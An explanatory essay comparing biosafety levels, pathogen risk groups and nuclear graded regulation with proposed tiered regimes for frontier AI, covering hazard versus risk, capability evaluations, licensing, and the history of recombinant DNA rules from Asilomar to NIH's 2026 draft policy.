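# Biosafety levels and nuclear categories as models for AI risk tiers

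## What a tiered safety regime is and why AI policy borrows from it

A tiered safety regime requires people who handle something dangerous to take stricter precautions as the danger grows. Regulators divide the dangerous things, or the work people do with them, into a few tiers and set requirements for each. Laboratories that handle microbes work at biosafety levels numbered one to four. Organisations that hold plutonium or enriched uranium work under categories that reflect how useful the material would be in a weapon. Both systems are decades old, and people who write rules for artificial intelligence have been copying from them since 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, modelled its 2023 AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and a US policy framework of November 2026 calls on the government to set hazard levels for AI.

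Whether the pattern fits AI depends on what goes into such a regime, and that begins with two words that people often use interchangeably.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm in given conditions with how severe the harm would be. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) illustrates the distinction in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger can badly injure a person, so it is a hazard wherever it lives. It poses little risk to visitors when it is in a zoo enclosure, but a serious risk to someone who meets it in the wild. The risk changes with exposure, which is the extent to which people come into contact with the tiger.

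BfR notes that "hazard" and "risk" have no standard definitions. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), defines risk as likelihood alone but then also grades risks by severity. The fourth edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) includes severity in its definition of risk. WHO's definition is more useful for tiering because likelihood alone could not justify a special tier for rare catastrophes.

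WHO also distinguishes initial risk, the risk of an activity without control measures, from residual risk, the risk that remains once staff have applied those measures. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the laboratory may have to add measures or stop the work.

The distinction heads off a circular argument. Suppose a zoo asks for its tiger to count as a low-tier animal, on the ground that the enclosure is excellent. If the regulator agrees, and the low tier doesn't require an excellent enclosure, the zoo may now let the fence rust. A regulator avoids the trap by assigning the tier on the hazard, or on the initial risk, and giving credit for safeguards only afterwards. (The same problem comes up with an AI model that refuses dangerous requests. The refusals are a fence, and somebody has to decide whether to classify the model with them or without them.)

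### The parts of a tiered regime

A country that wanted to regulate the keeping of wild animals by tiers would have to decide what to classify, what test assigns a tier, what each tier requires, what happens in doubtful cases, and how the tiers change over time.

A tiered safety regime for captive animals could classify species, individual animals, enclosures, or activities such as feeding by hand. A list of species is quick to apply, but it puts a cub in the same tier as its mother. Classifying activities follows the risk more closely, but somebody has to judge each activity.

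The test assigns a particular case to a tier. It works best on quantities that two inspectors would measure alike, such as body weight. In *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, lists factors that regulators might weigh for a nuclear installation. Several are plain measurements, such as the reactor's power and the amount and enrichment of the fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). Others are not, such as the installation's complexity and the "proven-ness" of its technology. Regulators rank the factors by their significance for safety and then typically combine them by professional judgement in consultation with experts, so even in the nuclear field the test is not always numerical.

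A tier has practical force because it carries requirements, which legislators can write as specific rules (a fence four metres high) or as broad principles (the animal must not get out). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the trade-off for AI. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give developers more certainty about what will satisfy the regulator, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change.

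Some animals will fit no entry on the list, such as a hybrid or a species that no zoo has kept before. Somebody must have the authority to assign a tier, and a provisional tier must apply until they do. A cautious regulator starts the animal in a high tier and moves it down as evidence comes in, while a permissive one starts it low and waits for a reason to move it up. The IAEA expects experts from different backgrounds to disagree when they rank safety factors. It recommends a documented process with clear, objective criteria, but accepts that the final decision will still rest on expert judgement.

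Over time, an animal may move to a different tier because someone has learned something new about it, or the tiers themselves may change. Google DeepMind changed its tiers for AI models in April 2026, when it added a new kind of capability level to a safety framework it had last revised in September 2025.

### Why regulators grade requirements

Tiered safety regimes rest on the graded approach, the principle that requirements should become stricter as risk rises. The IAEA defines this as matching the stringency of controls, "to the extent practicable", to the likelihood and possible consequences of a loss of control. The US Department of Energy's *Graded Approach* extends the principle to paperwork, so the amount of analysis and documentation, as well as action, should match factors such as the size of the hazard and the stage of the facility's life.

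A safety regime without tiers would hold every laboratory to one standard. If the government set that standard for the deadliest viruses, a clinic that runs routine blood tests would need a maximum-containment building. Most clinics could not afford one, and patients would go untested. If it set the standard for the clinic, people growing deadly viruses would work with little more than gloves and a sink. A compromise would still require more than the clinic needs, and it would not contain the deadliest viruses safely.

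When WHO announced the new manual in January 2021, it cited COVID-19 as a practical example. Staff handled the same virus under quite different precautions depending on whether they were doing rapid tests, PCR (which detects a virus by copying its genetic material) or isolation of the virus itself. The precautions ranged from those for settings outside any laboratory up to heightened controls. Mass testing could hardly have happened if every swab had required the precautions needed for growing live virus.

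Regulators also have to ration their own time. The IAEA describes their resources as generally limited, and it applies grading to inspection, review and enforcement as much as to the rules themselves. If inspectors gave every site equal attention, the riskiest site would get too little. Under HSA's rule, precautions at any given site should reduce risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

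Graded rules, however, depend on estimating the danger correctly. A site in the wrong tier has some, possibly all, of the wrong safeguards, whereas uniform rules require the same safeguards whatever the estimate. Operators near a boundary also have a reason to stay just below it, or to appear to.

Governments seem to find the graded approach easier to accept than to apply. Most IAEA peer reviews of national nuclear regulators have produced recommendations or suggestions about it, and member states told the agency that they still had difficulty applying it in a systematic and documented way. They had this difficulty even though nuclear inspectors can often measure the hazard.

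### Frontier models, capability evaluations and licences

Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI systems as highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The same model may write software, answer a question about chemistry and draft a letter. A model can fall behind the frontier without changing, because somebody releases a better one.

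Legislators have looked for criteria that are easier to measure. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, provided that they were also broadly capable or that their developers had designed them for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. This threshold is attractive because developers can count operations, but the count doesn't measure what the model can do, which is what people worry about.

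*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for computation. It also counts agents and robots that run on such models as frontier AI, and it says the boundary shifts with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. This definition is closer to what matters, but it leaves the whole problem of deciding what counts as frontier AI to whoever has to measure capability.

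That measurement is a capability evaluation, which is a test, or more often a set of tests, of what a model can do. Safety testers look for dangerous abilities, and might ask a model to break into a practice computer network or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. AI developers then compare the results with capability thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes these thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A tiered regime for AI would usually assign tiers by capability evaluation.

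This kind of evaluation comes closer to measuring hazard than risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. Showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the setting would allow harm.

A licence is permission that a regulator grants in advance, usually with conditions. Under the IAEA's nuclear safety standards, a facility or activity needs authorisation before it can go ahead, unless the regulator exempts it or accepts a simple notification. Inspectors later check that the licence holder meets the conditions, and the regulator can act against a holder who does not. A licence differs from a duty to test or to report because the licensed activity is prohibited until the regulator approves it. An AI licence would require a developer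 to get official approval before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill of that kind before the US Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

### Who proposed the older regimes as models

By October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and leading scientists had suggested that advanced AI could pose a risk on a par with nuclear weapons and needed similar international regulation (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*). Anthropic drew on biosafety levels the same year.

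The 2024 *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a US Senate document, drew on existing institutions and specialists rather than tiers. It named the Department of Energy as one possible overseer of frontier AI and recommended that any overseer employ specialists in fields such as biosecurity and nuclear security alongside AI scientists. The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* explicitly recommends that the United States treat AI as it already treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

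Ee and colleagues looked at fields that rely on several layers of defence, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that in all of them the technology is complex, failure has serious consequences, and accidents are hard to foresee. Frontier AI shares these features, which helps explain the appeal of borrowing from such fields. However, Ee and colleagues recommended cybersecurity as the richest source of lessons, so agreeing that AI resembles other dangerous technologies doesn't settle which one to imitate.

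Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still young, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. On those assumptions, they would begin mostly with broad principles and close oversight, build up regulators' capacity, and move towards specific rules over time. They concede that someone who rejects the assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules from the start. Much of the dispute over AI tiers is about whether anyone yet knows enough to write requirements for each tier that would still make sense in two years.

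### Why an AI model is harder to classify than plutonium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and its properties are the same in every laboratory. An inspector can weigh a sample and look up its other properties.

The developer of an AI model holds its weights, the numbers that make it up, but cannot simply read the model's abilities from them. Testers have to infer those abilities from how the model performs on the tasks they thought to try. Ee and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to generality, because it is hard to identify every capability of a system that people can adapt to a very wide range of uses.

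*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem using two sets. $K_{\text{relevant}}$ contains the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the settings under assessment, and $K_{\text{assessed}}$ contains those that evaluation has adequately characterised. The danger for a tiered regime is whatever is in $K_{\text{relevant}}$ but not in $K_{\text{assessed}}$. Evaluation can overstate or understate a model's abilities. If test questions have leaked into the model's training data, its score will exaggerate what it can do in practice, while a narrow test may miss an ability altogether.

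The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that some problems may appear only in real use, so no test before release would catch them. A customer can connect a model to new tools or give it wider permissions, and the system in use then differs from the one the testers examined. These changes can make a safeguard inadequate even though the underlying model has not improved.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating AI's cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The framework would leave CAISI, a government testing centre, to develop these methods later with the companies whose models it would test.

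Plutonium is the extreme case, and not every older hazard is as predictable. In some respects, a microbe is much more like an AI model than plutonium is. Scientists have to infer the properties of a newly discovered virus too, often from a few patients, and a virus copies itself and changes as it spreads. WHO also warns that the risk in a laboratory depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff as well as on the organism.

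## How biosafety rules match an organism to a level of containment

Microbiologists use two scales that run from one to four. Risk groups (RG1 to RG4) rank organisms by the disease they cause and by how well doctors can prevent or treat it. Biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) are sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features, and staff choose a level for a particular piece of work. Outsiders often confuse the two scales, as in the phrase "a level 4 virus".

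### Risk groups

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, keeps the American list of risk groups. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a notice that contains draft biosafety rules, explains what goes into them. Some factors belong to the microbe, such as how often it kills, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect someone. Others belong to the population, such as existing immunity and the supply of vaccines and drugs. Stony Brook University gives its laboratory staff NIH's definitions, which come down to this:

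| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Risk to the individual | Risk to the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG1 | None known | Not needed | Little or none | Minimal |
| RG2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Moderate | Low |
| RG3 | Serious or lethal | Sometimes available | High | Low to moderate |
| RG4 | Probably serious or lethal | Not usually available | High | High |

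RG3 and RG4 differ less in how ill a patient gets than in whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease and how far it may spread. In principle, a good new vaccine could therefore move an organism down a group even if the organism itself had not changed. The groups also assume a healthy adult, and NIH warns that pregnancy, weak immunity or some medicines can make a person more susceptible. A microbe missing from the list does not count as RG1 by default.

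Risk groups classify organisms, while biosafety levels apply to the work done with them. NIH calls the two scales "related but not equivalent". Work with an RG3 agent often takes place at BSL-3, but the right level may be lower or higher, depending on what staff will do with the agent and whether its genes have been altered. People who borrow "safety levels" for AI are borrowing the biosafety scale, at least in name, and they still need an equivalent of risk groups to classify the AI systems themselves.

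### The six steps of a risk assessment

A risk assessment connects the two scales. NIH and the main federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), jointly publish the standard American guide, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The first edition appeared in 1984 and the sixth in 2020, and CDC still presented the sixth as current in June 2026.

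*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL) describes its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means that staff start from the procedure they plan to carry out. It says that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions in every laboratory. Stony Brook University lists the six steps that staff follow instead.

Staff first identify the agent's risk group and its other hazardous properties, including how it infects people, how long it survives outside a host and how many organisms make an infectious dose. The infectious dose can be small. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, reports that the manual's sixth edition lowered its figure for the infectious dose of swallowed *Campylobacter*, a common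 cause of food poisoning, to between 350 and 800 organisms.

They then look at the procedure. Needles, animals, and large or concentrated volumes add danger, but the biggest concern is usually aerosols, the fine droplets that escape when someone pipettes a liquid or a centrifuge leaks. According to Stony Brook University, investigators suspect aerosols in up to 80% of reported laboratory infections. Workers don't notice breathing in a droplet a few thousandths of a millimetre across, whereas they generally notice a needle stick, splash or bite and can get treatment.

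In the third step, staff choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions. For example, NIH says that staff working with a respiratory virus in a BSL-2 laboratory may need respirators, which BSL-2 does not otherwise call for. This step depends on judgement because no formula turns the answers from the first two steps into a level.

In the fourth step, a biosafety professional, an expert on the subject, and the institution's biosafety committee or its equivalent review that judgement. The BMBL strongly recommends this review, and a regulator or funder may require it.

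In the fifth step, the head of the laboratory checks that the safety equipment works and that staff have the skills to handle the agent safely, can recognise hazards and know what to do in an emergency. Staff skills matter because even an excellent safety cabinet does little to protect someone who hasn't learned to work in one.

Staff review the risk assessment regularly, and whenever a procedure or a piece of equipment changes. ABSA International compares the process to the "plan, do, check, act" cycle that managers use for quality control. Staff may therefore have to reconsider a project's biosafety level even when the microbe is the same.

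### What each biosafety level adds

Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more. BSL-1 is for well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual* requires no special practices at this level. People work on open benches, in a room that need not be separated from the rest of the building. They wear laboratory coats, tie back long hair, wash their hands before leaving, and never eat at the bench or pipette by mouth. The room must have a door, a sink, and surfaces that are easy to clean, and it cannot have carpet.

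BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. Most of the requirements it adds concern training and habits. UNC-Chapel Hill restricts access while work is under way, requires staff to show that they are proficient, and offers them medical surveillance and any available vaccines. The main new piece of equipment is the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. Where possible, staff use the cabinet for anything that might produce a splash or an aerosol, which includes many everyday tasks, such as pipetting, shaking, blending and opening containers of infectious material. The laboratory must also have a way to decontaminate all its waste.

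At BSL-3 the building becomes part of the containment. This level is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, so many of its requirements concern air. ABSA International lists two self-closing doors in a row between the laboratory and the corridor, and ducted ventilation that keeps air flowing into the laboratory. A BSL-3 facility also has a hands-free sink near the exit and an autoclave (a steam steriliser), preferably inside the laboratory. Staff open live material only in a cabinet and take it out of the laboratory only in one container inside another. They wear solid-front gowns or coveralls and, where the work calls for it, respirators and a second pair of gloves. The sixth edition also clarified the annual testing that checks whether the facility still performs as it should.

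BSL-4 is for agents that spread through the air, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. It also covers related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. Staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. They inspect the containment and life-support systems every day and decontaminate all waste before it leaves. The walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell, which people enter through airlocks with airtight doors. The space has its own ventilation system, which does not recirculate air.

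Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* describes two designs for a BSL-4 laboratory. In a cabinet laboratory, staff handle the agent only inside a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box with built-in gloves. In a suit laboratory, staff wear a full-body suit with its own air supply. The suit is kept at a higher pressure than the room, so that air flows outwards through any tear.

The steps between biosafety levels are very unequal. A laboratory can go from BSL-1 to BSL-2 largely by training staff, restricting access and buying a biosafety cabinet, but reaching BSL-3 may require construction. UNC-Chapel Hill, a large research university, has no BSL-4 facility. An overcautious assessment is therefore cheap at the bottom of the scale and extremely expensive near the top, which probably helps explain why biosafety professionals have created intermediate levels.

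### One virus at several levels

Staff who assess a familiar microbe can start with the agent summary statements in the BMBL, which are short entries on particular bacteria, viruses, fungi, parasites and toxins. A typical statement describes past infections among laboratory workers, how the agent spreads in nature, the containment the editors recommend for different tasks, and special issues such as vaccines and permits. NIH treats the recommendations as minimum levels for standard procedures with known, unmodified agents, but still expects a risk assessment for each experiment.

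HIV shows how much the task can matter. NIH puts the virus in RG3, so a rule that simply matched the numbers would send every blood sample from a patient with HIV to a BSL-3 laboratory. CDC and NIH recommend something quite different. The University of Maryland's *Retroviruses, including Human and Simian Immunodeficiency Viruses (HIV and SIV)* (2021) reproduces their statement from the fifth edition of the BMBL (2009), which divides the work in three:

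- A technician who handles blood, body fluids or tissue from patients works at BSL-2.
- A researcher who grows the virus in research quantities, handles concentrated virus or does anything that may produce droplets works in a BSL-2 facility but follows BSL-3 practices.
- Staff who work with large volumes, or who prepare concentrated virus, need a full BSL-3 laboratory.

The virus is the same in all three cases, but the amount, the concentration and the possible routes of exposure differ. HIV infects laboratory workers mainly through contact with infected blood, so gloves and care with needles prevent most of the danger from a clinical sample. Those precautions protect much less against an aerosol of concentrated virus. When CDC and NIH wrote the statement, nobody knew whether HIV could infect a person through the respiratory tract, and the stricter rules for droplets appear to be a precaution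 against that possibility.

The boundaries are not always sharp, even on paper. The statement puts "manipulating" concentrated virus in the middle group and "preparation" of it in the strictest one, and a researcher could easily do both in an afternoon. Emory University's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV)* avoids the problem by treating growing the virus and handling it in concentrated form alike, allowing either BSL-3 or BSL-2 with BSL-3 practices. The biosafety committee at Vanderbilt University Medical Center can assign a level called "BSL-2+" to some HIV work, among other things, and a laboratory that uses it must write a separate safety manual. In practice, the four levels serve as reference points, and an institution can combine the practices of one with the building of another.

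The task hardly affects the containment level when an error could do serious harm and there is little evidence about the agent. In the fifth edition, CDC required BSL-4 for all work with Nipah and Hendra, two viruses that pass from animals to people, including work with patients' samples as soon as anyone suspected the diagnosis. The editors cited the unknown risks to laboratory workers and the possible effect on livestock if the virus escaped.

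The statements also change with new evidence. ABSA International reports that the sixth edition moved most handling of samples contaminated with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, up to BSL-3. The editors also added a warning that automated identification machines may misidentify this species and those that cause anthrax and brucellosis. A misidentification can lead a laboratory to follow the summary statement for the wrong organism and work at the wrong level.

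### Biosafety committees

The scientist who runs a project makes the first risk assessment, and usually wants the project to go ahead soon and at a reasonable cost. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) gives other people a say in that assessment. Under NIH's current rules, a university with NIH funding must register an IBC if it does research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material (DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made artificially). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* also requires institutions to publish the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025.

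Under NIH's draft rules, the committee would need at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, to represent the surrounding community. An institution with BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories would also have to appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and investigates incidents, and give that officer a vote on the committee. The committee would assess the risks separately from the scientist and review the facilities and staff training. Approval would last for up to three years, after which the scientist would have to reapply. Members could not vote on projects they were involved in or had a financial interest in.

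These conditions deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but three of the five members can still work for the institution that receives the grant. However, those members know things that a distant regulator would not, such as which laboratory has unreliable ventilation. NIH relies on that knowledge by letting the local committee demand stricter containment, even for projects NIH has approved itself.

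### Law, conditions of funding and guidance

American biosafety rules differ a good deal in legal force. The BMBL, which defines the levels, is only advice. CDC states that it is not meant as a regulatory document, but recognises "that some may use it in that way". Potts, an NIH biosafety official, notes in the slides *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* that no one polices compliance with it.

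Following the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* is a term of NIH awards for institutions that do this kind of research (NIH, 2026). An institution that ignores the guidelines can lose its grants. A company that takes no NIH money can choose whether to follow them.

Some rules are binding regardless of who funds the research. The Select Agent Regulations govern the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. The Bloodborne Pathogens Standard, from the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, protects employees who may come into contact with infected blood. States can add their own requirements. Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, lists the state's clinical laboratory standards alongside the federal rules and notes that they are consistent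 with the BMBL.

Advice in the BMBL can become an obligation. A state may write its standards to match the BMBL, or a funder may tell grant holders to use it, as NIH does in its draft, which makes the BMBL the "primary handbook" for risk assessments. BSL-2 could therefore be required for an experiment in one laboratory and only recommended for the same experiment in another laboratory on the same street. The BMBL's own language has also become slightly stricter. ABSA International found that in one part of the sixth edition, on safety equipment for animal work at the highest level, the editors had replaced "should" throughout with "must" or "is".

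### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization's earlier manuals used risk groups and four biosafety levels. When it prepared the fourth edition, WHO concluded that this had led to the "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly determined the level of laboratory it needed. Matching a risk group to the biosafety level with the same number doesn't account for the procedure or the competence of the staff.

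Cost was another reason. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* aims to match safety measures to the risk in each case, so that laboratories use their resources well and more people have access to tests and research. For example, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis is an RG3 agent, but the simpler tests for it may not need a BSL-3 building.

The fourth edition of the World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual replaces the four biosafety levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to every laboratory and cover good technique, training, the design of the room, the receipt and storage of specimens, waste, protective clothing, equipment, emergencies and occupational health. If a risk assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures. Maximum containment measures are for the most dangerous work. ABSA International's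 *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* notes that the manual comes with a short and a long template for the assessment, and with four completed examples.

WHO still ranks measures in three tiers of increasing strictness: core, heightened and maximum. Under the fourth edition, a laboratory first works out which measures the job needs, and "heightened" describes the result, whereas under fixed levels it picks a number first and then meets that level's list of requirements. Two laboratories may therefore both have heightened measures but use quite different ones.

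This flexibility makes inspection harder. An inspector can check a BSL-3 laboratory against a list, but has to follow the reasoning behind a tailor-made set of measures to check it. The method also needs skilled assessors, and the laboratories that could save the most money may have the fewest. A fixed level is crude, but it gives some protection against an assessor's bad judgement. The United States has so far compromised by keeping its four levels and adding a risk assessment before the choice of level.

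### The current revision of the NIH rules

The *NIH Guidelines* grew out of rules that NIH introduced nearly 50 years ago for research on recombinant DNA, and genetic engineering still defines their scope. As a result, they may not cover a scientist who grows a dangerous but unmodified virus, even though they cover one who modifies a far milder virus. NIH (2025) began revising the *Guidelines* in September 2025 to keep pace with what it described as evolving risks. It held six regional listening sessions and published its draft on 19 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. At NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026), officials proposed to finish the policy in the fall of 2026. It would take effect six months after publication, and the existing *Guidelines* apply until then.

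The draft would cover all laboratory research with agents, toxins or modified organisms that may endanger human health, including agents and toxins that nobody has altered. It would also cover more of the research within each institution, because a university with any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all such research on its premises, including work funded by others.

To keep this manageable, NIH would sort projects by who has to approve them. A single committee member or a small group could approve lower-risk work, such as research with unmodified RG2 agents. The current rules do not allow this kind of approval for the projects they cover. The full committee would review unmodified RG3 and RG4 agents and most genetic modification. NIH itself would approve the riskiest or most uncertain projects, including work with newly discovered agents that have no established level.

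NIH must now approve every request to work at a lower level of containment. Under the draft, local committees would decide requests for RG2 agents, while NIH would still make the first decision on any RG3 or RG4 agent. Once NIH had approved a lower level for that kind of work, committees could approve later requests themselves.

NIH has also asked whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether laboratories should rely on the biosafety levels in the BMBL. A ranking of natural organisms fits engineered ones less well every year. However, the draft relies heavily on risk groups to decide who reviews a project, and that decision must come before the detailed assessment that would justify a biosafety level. If NIH dropped risk groups, it would need some other quick, rough measure of hazard.

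## How biosafety handles organisms that are new, altered or disputed

A biosafety assessment usually starts with the record of who has caught an agent, by what route, and how ill they became. No such record exists for an organism that has not yet been made. Molecular biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from unrelated species and grow the combined DNA, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria.

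*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm over recombinant DNA research to a telephone call in June 1971. Donald Fredrickson was the director of NIH when it issued its first rules for this research. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, rang him to object. The usual laboratory bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, belongs to a species that lives in the human gut, and SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end the pause.

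### Containment by estimate at Asilomar

They decided that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk", and admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". They described four levels, which look a good deal like today's biosafety levels:

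| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Main containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds | Air pressure below that of the surroundings, and weakened host bacteria |
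| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts |

The scientists had no measurements of harm to support this ranking, so they relied on indirect evidence. They reasoned that if two kinds of bacteria already swap genes in the wild, making them do so in a laboratory probably creates nothing new. DNA from a mammal, especially a primate, might contain a hidden virus that could infect people, so they put it at a stricter level than DNA from a fish. These were reasonable guesses, but a mistake in the reasoning would have put a whole class of experiments at the wrong level.

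Berg and colleagues therefore wanted standards to be stricter at the start, and they called every assignment interim, meaning it could later be raised or lowered. They wanted a biological barrier as well as a physical one, in the form of host bacteria too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. If the ventilation failed, any bacteria that escaped would probably die. They expected these strains to make the work many orders of magnitude safer, but insisted that scientists test each one before relying on it.

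They thought nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available. These included copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

Fredrickson reports that four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. The next day, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

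### What persuaded NIH to relax the rules

NIH issued its first full *Guidelines* in June 1976. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, jokes that the committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". In his view, the rules clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not taken enough advice from experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in most of the laboratories, was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Berg and colleagues had already written in 1975 that little was known about how laboratory strains survive in the outside world, and that molecular biologists did not generally study such questions.

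The case for relaxing the rules was mostly about K-12. Researchers had isolated the strain from a patient in the 1920s, and after decades in the laboratory it was poor at colonising the human gut. In June 1977 specialists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired it, reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium needs many traits that together let it survive in the body, spread to other people and make them ill, and an inserted gene might supply one of those traits.

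NIH also planned a direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin would put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and see whether mice caught the virus from the bacteria. Opponents sued to stop the study, and a court ruled for the government in March 1978. The results appeared in 1979 and showed no infection in mice that had swallowed the bacteria. By then NIH had already relaxed its rules for the first time, relying mainly on what specialists inferred from the biology of K-12.

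The revision took much longer than the science required. NIH had issued the *Guidelines* without a procedure for changing them, and it had to produce an environmental impact statement. The rules barely changed for two and a half years. The version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others, and included a procedure for amending or abolishing the rules.

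NIH then lowered the physical containment for some K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempted K-12 research altogether in July 1981, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used the strain, so a conclusion about one bacterium exempted most of the field. It did not show that recombinant DNA was safe in general, because K-12's feebleness has no bearing on the risk of putting a new gene into an influenza virus.

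In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed turning the *Guidelines* into a voluntary code. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Laboratories at these institutions therefore still had to follow the rules after most of the original restrictions had gone.

Recombinant DNA has caused no disaster since, but that does not show that the early caution was a mistake. Fredrickson rejects judging the conference by this record, because nobody in 1975 could have known it. A clean record under strict containment also cannot show what would have happened without it. The evidence about K-12 was better than a clean record because it explained why the feared accident was unlikely.

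### Starting points for unidentified and altered organisms

Hospital laboratory staff often don't know what is in a sample, since finding out is the purpose of the test, and they can't convene a workshop to assess each one. The third edition of WHO's biosafety manual (2004) made BSL-2 practices the minimum for specimens that staff had too little information about. Staff also wear gloves and other protection when handling every patient's sample, so they don't have to guess which patients are infectious.

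This default assumes that an unknown sample contains something fairly ordinary, which is usually true. Laboratories move to stricter containment when a doctor suspects something worse, such as Nipah virus, but that does not protect the people who handle the first samples of an outbreak nobody has noticed yet.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was new in early 2020, and there was no vaccine or specific treatment, but CDC could draw on experience with the related SARS virus of 2003. CDC set precautions by task, as it had done with HIV, and advised BSL-2 for routine tests on patients' samples and BSL-3 for growing the virus. It could then tighten or relax the rules for one task without changing those for the other.

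NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would have staff assess an altered organism by starting from the risk of its parent and then asking how the change affects that risk. Some changes make an organism more dangerous, while others weaken it so much that it cannot reproduce. If someone has assembled an organism from several sources, perhaps with the help of AI, the parent may not be obvious. Staff would then look at the highest risk group among the sources and assume at first that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. They would also have to consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts.

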